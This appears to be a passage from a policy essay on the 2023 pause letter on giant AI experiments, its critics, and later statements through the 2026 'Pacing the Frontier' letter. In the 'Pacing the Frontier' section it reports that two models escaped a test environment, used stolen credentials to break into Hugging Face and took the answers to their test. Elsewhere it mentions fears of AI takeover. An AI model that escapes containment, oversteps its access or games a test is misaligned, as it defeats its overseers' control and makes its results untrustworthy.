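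The third study found a change of +0.11 points on the same measure, indistinguishable from zero. Its uncorrected P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 would fit the data poorly. The third study was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and everyone rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The earlier dip could be due to chance or to such details. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

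These experiments can't settle whether science-fiction worries "diverted resources" from real risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor had complained. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study what legislators, funders or newspaper editors do.

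Hoes's own conclusion, in a University of Zurich release, was that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. That is about as much as the data support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the same experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health. If so, FLI might have won more support by emphasising its critics' examples more.

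### Hinton, Spinellis, Aaronson and Yudkowsky: the wrong remedy

Hinton still worked at Google when the letter came out, and avoided criticising any company while he was there, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). After leaving, he explained why he had not signed.

Geoffrey Hinton was at least as worried as most of the signers. He had long assumed that machines with greater general intelligence than people were 30 to 50 years away, but now thought they might be only five years away. He feared they could decide to take over. But he thought the productivity gains were so large that not everyone would give them up, and told Allyn (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*, that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". He saw the same problem with companies. In remarks reported by MIT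 Sloan, he said that stopping might be rational, but that nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft under capitalism. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic". He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

Hinton was predicting how other people would behave. A pause by all key actors, which FLI had asked for, would not have given China the lead, but he didn't expect them all to pause. FLI answered the general worry about other countries by arguing that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. The first argument is persuasive only to people who already believe in the danger. The second works only for a short pause, and the letter asked for "at least six months." A longer pause would give regulators more time, but it would also give more time to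 any country that ignored it.

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI and let other companies catch up, including companies whose staff had signed the letter. He said an honest proposal would have set a much lower limit and a longer pause, because democracies can't pass the necessary laws in six months. He also found it insulting that FLI worried about "fulfilling" jobs after automation had already displaced so many factory workers and travel agents.

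FLI's reply on catching up doesn't answer him, since the letter expressly let rivals train models as powerful as GPT-4. The damage might have been small, though. LeCun expected competitors to match OpenAI fairly soon even without a pause. Spinellis's version would have made Hinton's problem worse, because more companies would have had to stop for longer.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, could imagine supporting a pause, perhaps after a single major human tragedy caused by a generative model. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he first put four questions to the signatories. Would their reasoning also have stopped the printing press or the internet? Why six months, rather than six weeks or six years? How would anyone know when it was safe to resume? And how could people who had mocked GPT as unimpressive now call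 it dangerous?

FLI had no good answer to the second and third questions because it had set no condition for ending the pause. The fourth question applies to people like Marcus, who feared mediocre AI. Aaronson replied that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was stupid, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so everyone should hurry to build it. This follows only if reliability improves faster than use grows. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per task but people give it five times as many tasks, the total number of mistakes will be 2.5 times as high.

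In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Henry Kautz had the opposite worry to Spinellis. He thought a government moratorium would never stay limited to six months or to language models, and that it would cripple American and European AI research for years while China pushed ahead.

Aaronson found one position consistent, that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he did not share it. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk but is not an academic scientist, could answer all four questions. He could say that AI is unlike the printing press because it could surpass us as we surpass orangutans, and that six months is far too short but better than nothing. He could also say that scaling can resume once people understand AI well enough to prove it harmless, and that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he respected everyone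 who had signed the letter but did not sign it himself because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted a complete shutdown, enforced if necessary by military strikes on data centres.

Bengio told people who thought a six-month pause was futile that every step in the right direction helps, as with climate change. Yudkowsky agreed that the pause would be an improvement but refused to sign because he thought the letter was too mild. Koppel had much the same fears as Yudkowsky but signed.

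Yudkowsky's case against waiting for clearer evidence is harder to dismiss. Aaronson was waiting for a tragedy, and LeCun for real harm in a small trial. LeCun pointed out that cars acquired brakes and seatbelts this way. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that people cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if AI fails on a small scale before it can fail on a large one. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small failure of the sort LeCun expects to learn from, but it does not show that the next failure will be small too.

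## What happened to the request, and the warnings that came later

The AI companies never agreed to a joint pause. Anthony Aguirre, in *The Pause Letter* (2024), gave FLI's verdict on the first anniversary: the companies had admitted the danger but had not paused, and "if anything they have sped up". The Future of Life Institute called its newsletter that month *A pause didn't happen. So what did?*

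OpenAI may have kept to the limit for a while without agreeing to it. In April 2023, Sam Altman repeated that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and added that it wouldn't for some time. But FLI wanted a joint pause, and this was one company's plan, which nobody outside could check.

Training compute, which FLI had suggested as a proxy for power, gives a rough idea of what came next. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is roughly GPT-4's scale, so some of the 33 probably don't exceed it, but others go far beyond it. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in the group's data above 10^26 operations, ten times that threshold. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

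Grok-3 came from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, the same year he signed the letter. This fits Spinellis's complaint that a pause would have helped OpenAI's rivals catch up. It doesn't prove bad faith, because someone can want everybody to stop and still refuse to stop alone. But Musk started a new competitor in a race that the letter had called out of control, which goes further than continuing existing work.

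Max Tegmark judged the letter more favorably than Aguirre did. Six months after its release, in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he said its key goal had been to make people feel safe expressing these concerns, and that the letter had achieved this. He conceded that the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and that the United States had no meaningful regulation. The letter calls for a pause and never mentions making people feel safe, so he was judging it by an easier test than the one FLI had set. Even so, most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees would have accepted his test.

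### Official responses

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reacted quickly, calling on governments on 30 March 2023 to implement its recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to CGTN's *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023). The press release, which Coordinates' *News Update* (2023) reprinted, refers to the pause letter without giving its title. It describes the letter as a call by "over 1000 tech workers" for a pause in training powerful systems, "including Chat GPT", although FLI had not asked anyone to stop ChatGPT.

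UNESCO didn't support a pause either. It used the publicity to promote its existing recommendation, which it said already provided "all the necessary safeguards". Fox News reported that UNESCO's member states had endorsed the recommendation in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered FLI with their own open letter. They agreed with some of FLI's concerns but not with its more alarmist claims, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a world summit on AI.

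Other measures followed the letter, but there is little evidence that it caused them. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order, which told developers to share safety test results with the government. He also lists the first global AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. He doesn't claim that the letter produced any of them. The letter can't have started the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021.

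The case that the letter helped bring about the summit, which Britain hosted, is somewhat stronger. The European legislators had asked for a summit, and Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed the letter, went on to chair the British government's taskforce on AI models. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had also responded publicly to the one-sentence statement about extinction from May 2023. Nobody can separate the effects of the letter and the statement from each other or from the effect of ChatGPT itself.

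The letter's best-documented legacy is a protest movement. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wrote that the name "pause" came from FLI's letter and that polls showing public agreement with the idea were an inspiration. PauseAI asks for an indefinite pause, until it is safe to resume. FLI is one of its funders.

### Three later statements

Scientists and AI company staff have since signed three other prominent statements. The table sets them beside the pause letter.

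| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training above GPT-4 for at least six months | No policy; treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | US help in building tools to pace AI development |
| Meant for | Anyone | Experts and public figures | Anyone | Employees of AI companies |
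| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Marcus | Signed | Did not sign | Unclear | Not eligible |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Opposes pacing |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. None of the three had signed the pause letter, though a false signature in Altman's name had appeared on it.

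Hinton and Scott Aaronson, who had both objected to the pause, signed the May statement, but Marcus did not. The company heads could sign it without changing anything they did, so sceptics suspected that their motive was public relations or a wish to shape regulation. By signing, they acknowledged the risk in public, but this was not evidence that they would slow down.

The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter in order to draw broader consensus. The organisers may have learned from the pause letter, which was two pages long and had just started a public quarrel about its details, but they don't appear to have said so.

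In October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement fixes two faults of the 2023 letter: it sets conditions for ending the ban, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with GPT-4. FLI probably made these changes because of the earlier criticism. This is again an inference, though an easier one, since the same organisation wrote both texts.

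In its new conditions, FLI didn't say how much agreement among scientists would count as broad, or who would measure public support. An optimist like LeCun could consider the scientific condition met long before Bengio did.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

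The statement is mostly about automating AI research, which the leading companies think they may soon be able to do. Each generation of models could then build the next one faster than people could, and models might become too capable for anyone to understand or control. Society may need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

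On launch day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By mid-September the total had reached 1,386, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had added a comment supporting the idea but warning that a bad implementation could make things worse.

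The signers were a small share of the companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes a count based on LinkedIn figures, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The proportion was much higher among senior leaders. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz found xAI, which had become part of Musk's SpaceX, conspicuously absent.

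The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement never mentions the pause letter, and the organisers don't seem to have discussed it in public. Their choice of "pace" over "pause" looks like a lesson from 2023, but this too is an inference.

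The signatories disagreed, as they had in 2023. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The signatories didn't define pacing either. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". On this reading, developers could speed AI up considerably and still be pacing it.

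Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause but complains that "no one knows what that means" or how to do it. FLI's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", had a similar problem. But FLI at least proposed a limit people could criticize, while the 2026 signatories left the limit for others to work out.

### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause. Mowshowitz quoted most of Soares's criticism and answered it.

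Soares objected first to the opening, which says that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by saying that the bridge might improve people's commutes.

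He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. Readers would take it to mean current problems, such as models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. He thought "security measures" would be useless against a superintelligence that was improving itself, and he wanted the statement to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Still, he was glad the statement existed and praised its frankness about automated research.

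Mowshowitz agreed with the replacement sentence but still defended leaving it out, because the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important people. They had separated preparing to act from acting, replaced "pause" with "pace", and avoided spelling out the full threat. Mowshowitz considered the ambiguity that bothered Soares deliberate and correct, since it allowed people to sign even if they were unsure about the danger or thought it too early to slow down.

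The May 2023 statement weakens part of this defence. It named extinction outright, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Blunt language about the danger evidently doesn't deter such people when nobody asks them to do anything, so the organisers might have been able to name the threat in 2026 as well, as long as they kept the request modest. Mowshowitz's argument about the request is stronger, since those same executives had not signed a letter that asked them to stop.

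The wording can't be the whole explanation, because circumstances had changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, links to the pause letter and says that pausing "made little sense back then" because he questioned what anyone would have done with the time. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a gold mine for such research. He would presumably have refused to sign in 2023 even if FLI had worded the letter more tactfully.

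Amodei's argument works only against a pause for technical research. FLI also wanted to give regulators, auditors and courts time to catch up, and they could have made use of six months whatever the models were like. Amodei himself gives public deliberation as a reason for slowing down now.

### Those who wanted an actual stop

Some people thought the request was too small. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the statement as a call to build a pause button, an idea its author had once supported. But the author had since decided that the idea appealed mainly because nobody could object to it, and that people should completely stop the AI industry's attempt to replace them.

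In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, and he quoted their companies' own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pausing if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar pledges in 2025 about "critical" levels of risk. Unlike FLI, which asked companies to accept a new limit, Sanders asked them to observe limits they had already announced.

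Other politicians preferred the milder request. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it by name within a week of its publication (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

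The premise that no company can slow down alone also has critics. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the companies were no longer in that game because the danger of continuing had become too great.

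For illustration, suppose a company gains 10 units by staying in the race and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If its own work adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, its expected loss is 5, less than the gain, so it carries on. If its work adds 15 points, the expected loss is 15, and it should stop even if no other company does. Irving thought recent events had put the companies in the second situation. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

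OpenAI did pause alone, at least in part, more than three years after FLI's request. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this as a pause in parts of its frontier development.

### Proposals and a lawsuit, September to December 2026

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do at once. The next steps in his proposal were coordination among companies in democracies and then worldwide coordination. White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call for a slower pace.

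Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The suit alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks.

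On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the principles one by one. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research should pause as soon as possible.

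According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the same day that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.
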